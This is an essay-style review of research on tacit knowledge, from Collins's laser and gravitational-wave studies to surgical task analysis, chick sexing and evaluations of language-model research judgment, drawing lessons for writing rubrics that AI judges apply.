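| | Before | After | Could a sentence convey it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping out air | About two and a half hours before every run | About half that, except for final measurements | Yes |
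| Length of suspension | Similar to that in a full-scale detector | As short as possible | Yes |
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk | Yes |
| Grease | A commercial laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from the experimenter's skin | The type, but not the right amount |
| Persistence | Accept a value that several runs in one morning agree on | Make tiny adjustments for days before believing it | Partly |

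Most of these changes would fit in a short list of instructions. The Russians had published some of the information in a book. It included a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins points out that readers could easily take the drawing for a schematic. The book also mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal.

Checkhov used skin grease and lard interchangeably on the thread. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) is therefore a little misleading in describing a mystery that Western researchers solved by realizing that one of the Russians ran the thread across his nose or behind his ear. The harder problem was how much grease to use. With too much, the crystal wobbled, and with too little, the thread stuck and slipped. One of the Glasgow physicists told Collins that "there's a feel for what's enough and what's too much".

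Collins suggested that scientific papers report how difficult an experiment is, which he called a second-order measure of skill. Someone who expects to learn to ride a bicycle in one minute will soon conclude that nobody can ride one, and a laboratory that expects an easy measurement may likewise give up too early. In his illustration, the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and a new sample now takes about 7 runs, with a range of 1 to 13. Readers can't learn how to do the experiment from these figures, but they can learn that three failures are no reason to stop.

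### Other explanations for the failures

Some scientists in the laser study deliberately withheld the missing knowledge, so the study does not show that it could not be written down. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article should prove that its authors had done the work, but never contain enough for anyone else to do it. Another scientist said he had told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Several laboratories feared that larger competitors would take their ideas. In 2021 Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information, but some of his interviewees at the time said that the early articles would have been more misleading than helpful. If they were right, those articles are poor evidence of what a careful and willing author could convey.

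A fairer test had just begun when Collins published, so its result was not yet known. A new article gave scale drawings, photographs, instructions for making a special tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to use graphite electrodes instead of aluminium.

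The sample is another weakness. Collins asked laboratories whom they knew, and this was unlikely to lead him to the most important counterexample, a laboratory that had succeeded using articles alone. His three additional checks were useful, but none found more than four of the seven laboratories. If the checks missed laboratories independently, at rates of 4/7, 3/7 and 6/7, a laboratory would have had about a one in five chance of escaping all three. An isolated laboratory might well have been harder to find than the others. Because visits were not assigned, the laboratories that arranged them may also have been more determined or better connected.

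Collins allowed in 1974 that someone could reinvent the laser without any contact, and he noted that a British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. He also said that laser building probably illustrated his point unusually well, because the field was new and much of the knowledge was embodied in visible objects. In the sapphire case, an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently replicated the Russian results with a tungsten wire. So experimenters can acquire such a skill through contact, but patient trial and error can also work if they can tell when they have succeeded.

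Much of the missing knowledge later became ordinary technical information. Hackaday's *How About a Nice Cuppa TEA Laser* (2020), an article for electronics hobbyists, calls TEA lasers "dead easy to make". These lasers use nitrogen or air, so they aren't quite the device Collins studied, and the article accompanies a video, which can show things text can't. But the lesson about inductance, which people in 1970 didn't know was worth mentioning, is now easy to put in writing. Hackaday's *Got Junk?* explains that a certain kind of capacitor is ideal for the triggering circuit because it has very low inductance.

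### Repeating 193 cancer experiments

A much larger project began in 2013, when a team set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers on cancer biology. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report that team members read each paper and its supplements closely but couldn't write a complete protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original authors for clarification. They needed few clarifications for 17 experiments, some for 77, moderate ones for 60, and strong or extreme ones for 39.

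Most of the missing details that Errington and colleagues describe were ordinary. Even a relatively complete paper lacked catalogue numbers for its materials and the density at which the researchers grew their cells. One of the least complete omitted how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, how they injected them, and on which days they took measurements. Researchers could have written all of this down. So the project is strong evidence that experts leave out a great deal when writing for other experts, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't have included it.

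The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and gave no help or didn't reply for 32%. Authors who were asked for more clarification were only slightly less helpful (the correlation was −0.20). One author answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". The author may have been avoiding the question, or may have thought this was a complete answer, as it would be within the author's own laboratory. Similarly, the criterion "Gives appropriate safety advice" could seem complete to a physician who has given such advice for twenty years.

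Besides getting clarifications, the team sent its protocols for expert peer review before starting work, and it often had the original materials. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments it started needed further changes, and the team managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of these. In one experiment, tumour cells were supposed to glow so that researchers could follow the disease in mice, but the first attempt produced no detectable light. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and could then continue. In another, at least 80% of the cells had to express a particular gene. The team obtained new cells and tried changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached that level and eventually stopped.

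A replication may fail because the original laboratory had a skill that its members didn't know how to describe, because the replicators made a mistake, or because the original result depended on an error. Errington and colleagues consider all three possible. A failed replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right unless there is other evidence that the original experiment worked.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results of the 50 experiments the team completed. It counted an effect as replicated if it succeeded on at least three of five statistical criteria, and 46% did. Where the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. Replication success had no consistent relationship with either the original authors' sharing of materials or the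 quality of their clarifications.

If missing know-how had caused most of the failures, better clarifications should probably have helped. The comparison is only suggestive, because the authors chose how much to help and most of the planned experiments never reached this stage. The help also came mainly as written feedback and materials, which the Glasgow group's experience suggests may be much less useful than a week in the same room.

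### When experts blame a lack of skill

Scientists can easily appeal to tacit knowledge to defend their work when others can't repeat it. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that listening to Mozart temporarily improved people's performance on reasoning tests. When other researchers couldn't find the effect, Rauscher said they weren't good enough at running the experiment (The New York Times, 2026). Years of further work produced little evidence for the effect.

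The cancer project encountered a milder form of this. Before one experiment, peer reviewers accepted that the team would have to use somewhat different cell lines from the original study. After the results disagreed with the original, reviewers suggested that the cell lines might be why. They could have been right, but experts can always find some difference between two experiments once they know the results differ, so the explanation has little weight until someone tests it.

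Psychologists have tried to measure directly whether an original author's help makes a replication more likely to succeed. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants repeated a well-known experiment which had found that reminders of death made people defend their cultural worldview more strongly. Some laboratories had help from the original authors and others didn't, but neither group reproduced the finding, so the project couldn't show whether such help makes a difference. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020), which reanalysed the data under many rules about which participants to include, largely found evidence against the original finding.

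Many Labs 5 (Ebersole et al., 2020) retested ten psychology findings whose original researchers had raised concerns about the design of earlier replications. The team revised the protocols, had experts review them, and ran both versions in several laboratories each. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the earlier ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. The expert-reviewed revisions evidently made very little difference. The most likely reason is that the true effects were small or absent, in which case more skill would not have restored them.

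Many Labs 4 compared laboratories with and without the original authors' help, but there was no effect to reproduce. The TEA laser, by contrast, certainly worked, but nobody controlled which laboratories had contact with its builders. A good test of personal contact would need both a controlled comparison and a result that everyone agrees is real.

### What carries over to rubrics

Perhaps the most useful lesson for rubric writers is that experts leave gaps even when they write for other experts. Replicators in the cancer project discovered many of these gaps because they couldn't inject a mouse without deciding how many cells to inject. But an AI judge scoring the item "includes an adequate warning about side effects" can apply its own standard of "adequate" and return a 1 or a 0 without anyone learning that the rubric left the standard open. Developers could ask the judge, or a second physician,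 to note every decision that the rubric left open. The physician who wrote the rubric could then answer those questions, much as the original authors answered the replicators.

An expert's account of what she does can also be wrong in a way that questions won't reveal. The New York Times describes a start-up called Transfyr that uses cameras, microphones and AI to record laboratory work in detail. Its system recorded Charlie Low, a technician whom colleagues admired for her "magic hands", extracting RNA from cells. She was supposed to let a reaction run for 90 seconds but was giving it 120, because she started her timer late. She hadn't noticed, and the extra time improved the result. If she had written the protocol, she would presumably have put 90 seconds.

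Here an expert knew something without recognizing it, and once the recording revealed it, a single number was enough to pass it on. Recordings are less likely to help where experts disagree about what counts as good work. Collins told the newspaper that he was optimistic about Transfyr because it works in molecular biology, a mature field, but doubted that its approach would reveal much in fields where scientists agree on far less. Brian Nosek, one of the leaders of the cancer project, wants a controlled test in 50 laboratories, with half of the experiments recorded.

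Collins's idea of reporting difficulty would be easy to adapt to rubrics. For each item, a rubric could state how often two physicians agreed when they applied it to the same answers. If they agreed on 48 of 50 answers for one item and on 31 for another, a developer would know that the second item needed more explanation or some examples. The developer might also give that item less weight.

The biggest difference between these laboratories and rubrics is how people know they have succeeded. A working TEA laser produced a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins explains in Physics Today that he couldn't study early gravitational-wave detectors in the same way, because scientists disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything. A reply to a frightened patient is more like the detector, since usually the only test of its quality is expert opinion.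 Even a developer who trains a model entirely on a rubric will therefore need experts to judge some replies directly to find out whether the rubric works.

Judging may also require less unwritten skill than making, so the laboratory studies may exaggerate how much a rubric has to convey. Someone who couldn't have built a TEA laser could still see that the wall was smoking, and Lambert similarly says that people find it easier to choose between answers than to write one. The Glasgow physicist's feel for the right amount of grease is a possible counterexample, because he couldn't put that judgment into words. But he told Collins that there probably hadn't been quite enough grease after the run had given a lower value than he expected, so this doesn't show that he could have predicted the result.

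The failed attempts to learn to build a laser from people who had all the details but had never built one are harder to interpret. An AI judge is in a similar position to those people, since it has read a great deal about medicine but never treated a patient. But they failed to teach a practical skill, and they might still have been able to tell a good account of laser building from a bad one.

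## Tests of whether conversation without practice gives expert judgment

After his study of the laser builders, Harry Collins went to almost every conference and workshop that gravitational-wave physicists held from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He couldn't do the calculations, contribute to the papers or help build the detectors, but he came to believe that he understood the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgments about it.

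Interactional expertise is Harry Collins's term for the ability to talk and judge as a field's practitioners do. People gain it through long conversation with practitioners, without doing the work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work itself. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2017) notes that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in much the same position as he was in gravitational wave physics, a field he did not practice.

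An AI judge also knows medicine through language, without having practiced it. If talk is enough for judging, the AI judge might apply a medical rubric much as a physician would. If judging also takes practice, the rubric would have to supply what practice teaches, or physicians would have to keep scoring answers themselves.

The idea grew out of an argument over whether computers could be intelligent without bodies like ours. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that they couldn't. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who was fluent in conversation. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, recall that Collins sided with Lenat. A community needs both its language and its practices, but an individual member may manage with the language alone. For example, a society whose members couldn't sit down would not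 talk about chairs as we do, but one person who can't sit can learn to talk about them from people who can.

Collins and Evans then proposed a deliberately bold hypothesis that someone with enough interactional expertise can do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They admit that this is hard to prove or disprove, because a person who fails the test may not have had enough conversation, and a person who passes may have picked up some practice. When Ribeiro found that people with more practical experience understood a field better, Collins and Evans replied that such people also hear more conversation in the field. The reply is fair, but Collins had visited many laboratories, so his own understanding may not have come purely from conversation.

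The hypothesis is about learning through conversation, not reading. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the two sociologists' classification, ranks knowledge gained from a field's literature below interactional expertise, because a reader may not learn what matters to the people in the field. A language model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, but it did not take part in the experts' discussions of what they had read.

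### The imitation games

Collins and his colleagues tested interactional expertise with a game that was the forerunner of the Turing test. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to, and tries to tell which is which. In the best-known version, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. Judges couldn't distinguish them from people who did, according to a passage by Collins quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). He attributes this to the colour-blind people having spent their lives among people who talk about red and green.

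A second game used perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note on hearing it. Most people have rarely talked with anyone about what this is like, so the hypothesis predicts that they will be bad at pretending to have it. The judges could tell the pretenders from people who had it. This makes it less likely that the colour-blind players succeeded only because the game is easy to bluff.

Collins and Evans expected blindness to be too hard a case, and say they were surprised when blind players passed as sighted. Sighted players were worse at passing as blind. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, give the likely explanation that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk with anyone blind.

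The games had two weaknesses as measurements. Judges made up their own questions, so a judge with poor questions could let a weak pretender through. Some people also played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. Arsal and colleagues changed the design to address both problems. Eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group, and separate judges then read the transcripts one at a time. This study also found evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by immersion in it.

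Research that involved no pretending had a similar result. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports on a study of 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people, which found that the blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone. But colour is an easy subject to learn this way because everybody talks about it, whereas specialists discuss the finer points of their work mostly with one another.

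### Collins's physics examination

Collins also played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist seven technical questions. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven said they couldn't tell which was his, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

Physics World's *spot the physicist* notes that the rules excluded mathematical questions. This helped him, since such questions would presumably have exposed him at once. The test also had no comparison group. If the questions were fairly easy, an astronomer who had never worked on gravitational waves might have passed too.

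In 2015 Collins ran a larger test that dealt with the second problem. It had eight questions, including how a detector's sensitivity would change at different frequencies if its laser were ten times as powerful. The nine people who answered were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers saw the 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so one person's eight answers could total between 8 and 32.

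| Who answered | Marked by four other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by two physicists from outside the field | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 28 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
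| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
| *Physicists' lead over social scientists* | *10* | *7* | *0* | *4* | *12* |

The specialists gave Collins marks close to those of the physicists he had spent so long with, and well above those of scientists who did research in a neighbouring field. The best of those scientists had gone to gravitational-wave seminars for years and had read papers in the field for review committees, but this evidently didn't give them the same understanding. The groups were tiny, though, and Collins organized the test himself.

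The marks also show who could recognize a good answer. The ordinary social scientists gave every group about the same score. The two outside physicists, who worked on optics and particle physics, did only a little better. One gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins finds this puzzling and suspects it had to do with style. The other physicist's marks were close to random. Training a model on the social scientists' marks for these questions would have done almost nothing to make it favor a specialist's answer over an amateur's.

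The four-point scale is a very short set of written criteria, but it didn't help the social scientists, because a marker has to know gravitational-wave physics to see whether someone else knows it. Nobody gave them a list of the points a good answer to each question should contain. That would have been an excellent test of a rubric. If the list had raised the lead in their column from 0 to 8 or 9, it would have contained most of what the specialists used to tell the answers apart.

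Collins's own marking is encouraging for the use of AI judges. Although he couldn't do the physics, he put the other three groups in the same order as the specialists did, with gaps between the groups at least as wide. He gave himself the highest mark, but he was marking four months after answering and recognized only two of his own answers.

He also made a mistake on one question. When asked what noise a proposed detector would avoid by being underground, he thought mainly of wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. He marked the physicists down for answering differently. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. A rubric he wrote for this question in 2015 would have led graders to mark the correct answer wrong.

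Collins takes this as evidence that interactional expertise fades without constant contact. But the newer view was in print by 2011, in a review article he quotes, so reading could have corrected him as well as conversation. Similarly, a developer could update a rubric from recent articles if someone noticed it needed updating.

### Knowing what to ignore

Some of what Collins had lost was harder to replace. In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist who had long claimed to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his old results to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked people in the field about it, he found that he was the only one who had read it, because Weber's reputation had fallen so low that the others didn't bother. The paper looked respectable, and in 2015 it got through the automatic screening that the preprint server arXiv applies to new submissions.

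Collins calls this skill *domain-specific discrimination*, the "non-technical" expertise that technical experts use to judge one another. It depends on knowing the people being judged. In September 2015, when physicists were emailing one another about their first real detection, he saved 104 messages from the first two days, sent by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, and a few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could follow the physics in the messages, but often couldn't tell how seriously to take an argument because he didn't know the person making it.

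To study this skill, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper which argued that the standard type of detector couldn't work. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They still chose not to pursue it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, list eight reasons:

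1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways that are hard to state.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by the same author.
6. The author had achieved little in science.
7. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited one another.
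8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and such attacks were out of date.

The first reason is Collins's own, and the physicists gave the other seven. Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of them as tacit. They say someone could make an index of self-citation for the seventh reason, but that it would be hard to know where to set the limit.

This seems too strong. A program can look up a journal's standing or an author's publications, so a rubric could include rough versions of reasons 3 to 6. It would struggle to specify when to make an exception. A rule against authors with little track record would save much reading but reject every newcomer, and the physicists knew that they risked missing an unknown Einstein. The field had also once taken seriously a surprising claim by Weber about the sensitivity of his detectors, because he had earned its respect at the time.

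Most of these reasons are about who wrote the paper and where it appeared. They don't help a physician compare two answers from the same model, because the physician has to judge what the answers say. They matter more when the answers cite research. Suppose a rubric item requires that an answer "relies on credible studies". Specialists may know that one group's results seldom hold up, even if nobody has published this. An AI judge that has only the published papers would probably accept those results.

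### What language models don't hear

Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn such judgments mainly from speech, within small groups that control who can join. Collins and Thorne count emails between people who already know each other as a continuation of speech. New ideas circulate in these groups first, and most are dropped before much is written about them. Language models have no access to these conversations, so they should do well on questions that experts have settled and written about, and badly on questions that experts still dispute. In the terms of Collins's 2010 book, models lack a route to the experts' collective tacit knowledge.

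The argument is plausible, but Collins and Thorne didn't test it on the judgments it is about. The language models in the 2026 article answered two unrelated questions. Only physicists judged the fringe paper, in a survey that Collins published in 2014. Some summaries are wrong about this. You On AI's *The Imitation Game (Collins)*, for example, says that Collins and Thorne found language models unable to reproduce the physicists' reasoning about fringe papers.

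Collins and Thorne asked language models two questions. One was whether vaccines cause autism, and the models all said no. The other was a variation on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three boxes, two containing goats and one a car. The host then opens another box to show a goat, and the contestant can double the chance of winning the car by switching to the last box. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. They put it to 20 models in April 2025, and all of them advised switching. All ten people whose answers they analysed suggested that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

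Collins and Thorne predicted that models would get this right within a year or two, because people would have discussed it online by then. They think much of the apparent improvement in models comes from such discussion, and that models fail on questions nobody has written about. This is hard to reconcile with mathematics. Hall and Myers (2026) observe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that AI has been solving very complex open mathematical problems at a remarkable rate. Nobody had written down the solutions to these problems. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute original work in fields with fixed, agreed rules. Their argument is more convincing if limited to fields where experts settle what counts as good work by talking to each other.

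Even there, they mention that people can get round the problem by inserting parts of expert conversation into a model "by hand". Rubrics can do this. For example, a specialist can write an item warning against a study that her colleagues privately distrust, which gives the judge information it could not have read elsewhere. They also imagine a model that listens to physicists talk for years, as Collins did, but they think it would still need a general apprenticeship in physics first, which Collins never had.

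In a related experiment, reported in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up two customized versions of ChatGPT, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a server for unorthodox physics, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Two physicists then gave the answers to eleven questions marks out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the customized versions mostly between 0 and 2.

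The customized versions were following instructions, so their low scores don't show that a model left to itself would take fringe papers seriously. The ordinary version's scores suggest that it doesn't do so on settled questions. A better test would give an unmodified model a mixture of mainstream and fringe papers, with the authors' names removed from half of them, and ask it which deserve further study. But the experiment does show how completely a model may adopt the standards in a document. The non-physicists on the team also said they couldn't have told the good answers from the bad ones without help. A developer who gave an AI judge a mistaken rubric might have the same trouble recognizing its bad judgments.

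Collins and colleagues also asked several models to write up an imaginary discovery, in which a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralled into a black hole of 1,000. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none flagged that the signal's frequency would be too low for the detector. Collins, who isn't a physicist, devised the question, so an interactional expert caught errors that the models missed. But the prompt asked for an article, not a check, and some models may have just followed the instruction. The limit on a neutron star's mass is also in many textbooks, so a lack of access to private conversation can't explain why models missed it.

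### Models that choose experiments well

Another way to test judgment is to see what happens when someone acts on it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research, using eight problems such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed an experiment, a second model with a fixed role wrote and ran the code, and the first model read the results and decided what to try next. The model under test had up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

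The measure is a multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert.

This is strong evidence that a machine can exercise expert judgment in research without having belonged to a group of experts. The score measured how well the resulting systems worked, so the model couldn't have won by sounding like a researcher. In a further test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of those experiments and the results of earlier ones. This is closer to an AI judge's task, because the models had to assess each proposal without carrying it out. Their accuracy was halfway between that of repeating the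 last score and the best that random variation allows.

It is much harder to say where this judgment came from. AI researchers publish an unusual amount of their work, including code, so a model's training text can include things that people in other fields only pass on in speech. Developers also train models on programming tasks that software can check. That training is something like practice, so Opus 5.5 is a poor example of conversation without practice. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the improvement they measured may be a by-product of general progress, but they didn't compare models with and without particular kinds of training.

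Some of the judgment may also have come from feedback during the task, since the model saw a reliable score after each submission. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall wasn't statistically significant. The experts in the comparison could still see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would do against experts under the same conditions. Still, physicians and models rarely get a reliable score the same day when they write to a frightened patient.

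The experts were better at judging whether a result could be due to chance. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Its training data surely included the advice to do so, but, like Ryle's chess player, it seems not to have applied the maxim at the right moment. A written criterion could help here by making the check compulsory.

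However, the models and the people didn't differ in novelty. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and neither these nor the human submissions contained any component that was new to the literature.

TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, so it didn't measure whether models can tell which problems are worth solving. Models seem weaker at that. Hall and Myers found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. When Anthropic asked models to choose between proposals for safety research, its Fable 5 model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that models' research proposals matched the broad directions that scientists took the following year but fell far behind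 on concrete approaches.

This is roughly what Collins would predict if researchers learn what is worth doing from one another's conversation. It would also happen if models had less chance to practise, because the value of a research question may take years to become clear and no program can score it quickly. Agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of good judgment, because a model would have lost marks on *IdeaTaste* for proposing an excellent experiment that nobody ran in 2026.

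## Experiments in which experts state criteria and examiners apply them

It is hard to list everything a researcher knows about choosing a good question, but someone can count the steps of a surgical operation and check which ones a surgeon mentions. In other experiments, researchers give novices or examiners written criteria and check whether their judgments come closer to those of experts.

### What surgeons leave out

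Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then asked them to add anything they had missed. An interviewer later went through the recordings with structured questions about the decisions behind each surgeon's actions, a method psychologists call cognitive task analysis.

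Sullivan and colleagues used the answers to make a checklist of 26 essential steps and a second list of decisions. They then checked how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching. A surgeon got credit for explaining a step only if they described how to do it.

| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
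| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. A surgeon who has done a thousand colonoscopies no longer attends to most of the steps, so they don't come to mind when she describes the procedure.

The list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, and a single analyst compiled it. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a better design, in which three more surgeons helped supply the list. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the throat that lets a patient breathe. The three experts who taught it left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and explained how to do only 13% of the actions. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) similarly reports that surgeons describing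 an emergency artery repair from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview gave a much fuller account, but Clark and colleagues interviewed only one surgeon this way, who may just have been good at explaining.

These figures measure how much experts forget to say. They are often taken as measurements of tacit knowledge, but they can't measure knowledge that is impossible to put into words, because a step was listed only if some surgeon eventually described it. Much of what experts forget to say can be recovered. In the cricothyrotomy study, the experts described 20 of 46 items unprompted and 31 when an interviewer questioned them. Colleagues supplied the other 15, so a developer who wants a complete rubric should probably question several physicians.

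The lists also make the written account look more complete than it is. One of the colonoscopy decisions is "how much you can push without causing harm". A surgeon who mentioned this would get credit for it, but a resident who read it would know only that pushing too hard is dangerous, not how hard is too hard.

Careful questioning takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of one procedure took about 30 hours. At that rate, preparing rubrics for the 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work. A rubric for one question should take much less time than an account of an operation, but careful questioning is still more feasible for a constitution, or for a few dozen important rubrics, than for a whole training set.

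Experts may also omit less when judging than when describing their own work. A surgeon who forgets to mention a step might notice immediately if a resident skipped it.

### A rule for sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males as soon as they hatch, but the two look almost identical. Professional sexers examine the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent, for about half a second. The five sexers interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) averaged 99.4% accuracy at their best and could sort about 960 birds an hour.

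Philosophers like the example of chicken sexing because the experts often can't say how they do it. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* quotes one sexer as saying of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognize objects, had tried and failed, on and off for almost twenty years, to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of 18 pictures.

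Biederman and Shiffrar then watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in each picture. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bead usually bulged in males and was flat or hollow in females. They sketched this contrast, and Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

They tested the rule on students and academics who had never sexed a chick. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures once. About half then spent about a minute reading a sheet with drawings that showed where to find the bead and what shape to look for. Everyone then sorted the pictures again in a new order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read the sheet and fell from 59% to 54% among those who didn't, so the improvement didn't come from practice.

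To check whether the novices had improved by using a cue that professionals ignore, Biederman and Shiffrar calculated how often each group got each of the 18 pictures right, and correlated the two sets of results. The correlation rose from 0.21 before the novices read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards. The instructed novices mostly got the same pictures wrong as the professionals did, which is good evidence that the rule described something the professionals were using.

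This is probably the best single piece of evidence that expert judgment can be written down, but it doesn't show that a minute's reading gave anyone a professional's skill. The pictures came from an article about rare and difficult types, and the professionals themselves got only 72% of them right. They were used to live birds, whose beads they could squeeze to see the shape better. Biederman and Shiffrar also estimated how each group would do if the types appeared as often as they do in commercial flocks.

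| | The 18 pictures | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before reading the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Even 89.8% accuracy would be far too low for commercial hatchery work. One employer in the 1960s paid a cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a professional with 99.4% accuracy would earn about 78 cents per hundred chicks, and someone with 89.8% accuracy would owe $2.67.

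The sexers said they had reached 95% accuracy in only two or three months, but had taken several more years to learn the rare types in which the usual contrast is hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of those types would speed up the learning. So a sexer can use the rule for common cases and examples for many of the others, much as an examiner uses a rubric with marked answers attached.

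Carlson pointed to the difference between males and females, and two psychologists who knew a lot about shapes wrote the rule describing it. Some of the sexers described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so anyone who asked could already have learned part of the rule. But none of them remembered seeing a diagram like the one on the sheet during training. They had learned by sorting live birds and having an expert check the results.

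The rule was also unusually easy to apply and to test. Everyone can tell a bulge from a hollow, so the reader needed no further instructions. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they could cut it open to check its sex. A physician who proposes a rule for breaking bad news can't check it that way, and the people who apply the rule may disagree about which replies satisfy it.

Horsey argues more generally that people who can't explain how they recognize something are using separate cues without being aware of them. Experienced birdwatchers recognize a species by its "jizz", an overall look they can't break down into features. When Britain needed to train people to identify aircraft during the Second World War, the enthusiasts who were best at it didn't know how they had acquired the skill. Horsey's best evidence comes from reading, in which adults feel they recognize whole words at a glance.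 When experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", people often said yes, so they must have been converting the letters into sounds.

This is a good argument against assuming that no rule exists because recognition feels immediate, but a weaker reason to expect a short rule. An expert might use two cues or two hundred, and the importance of one cue might depend on several others. Chick sexing may have become famous partly because its best cue turned out to be so simple.

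### Inferring criteria from experts' work

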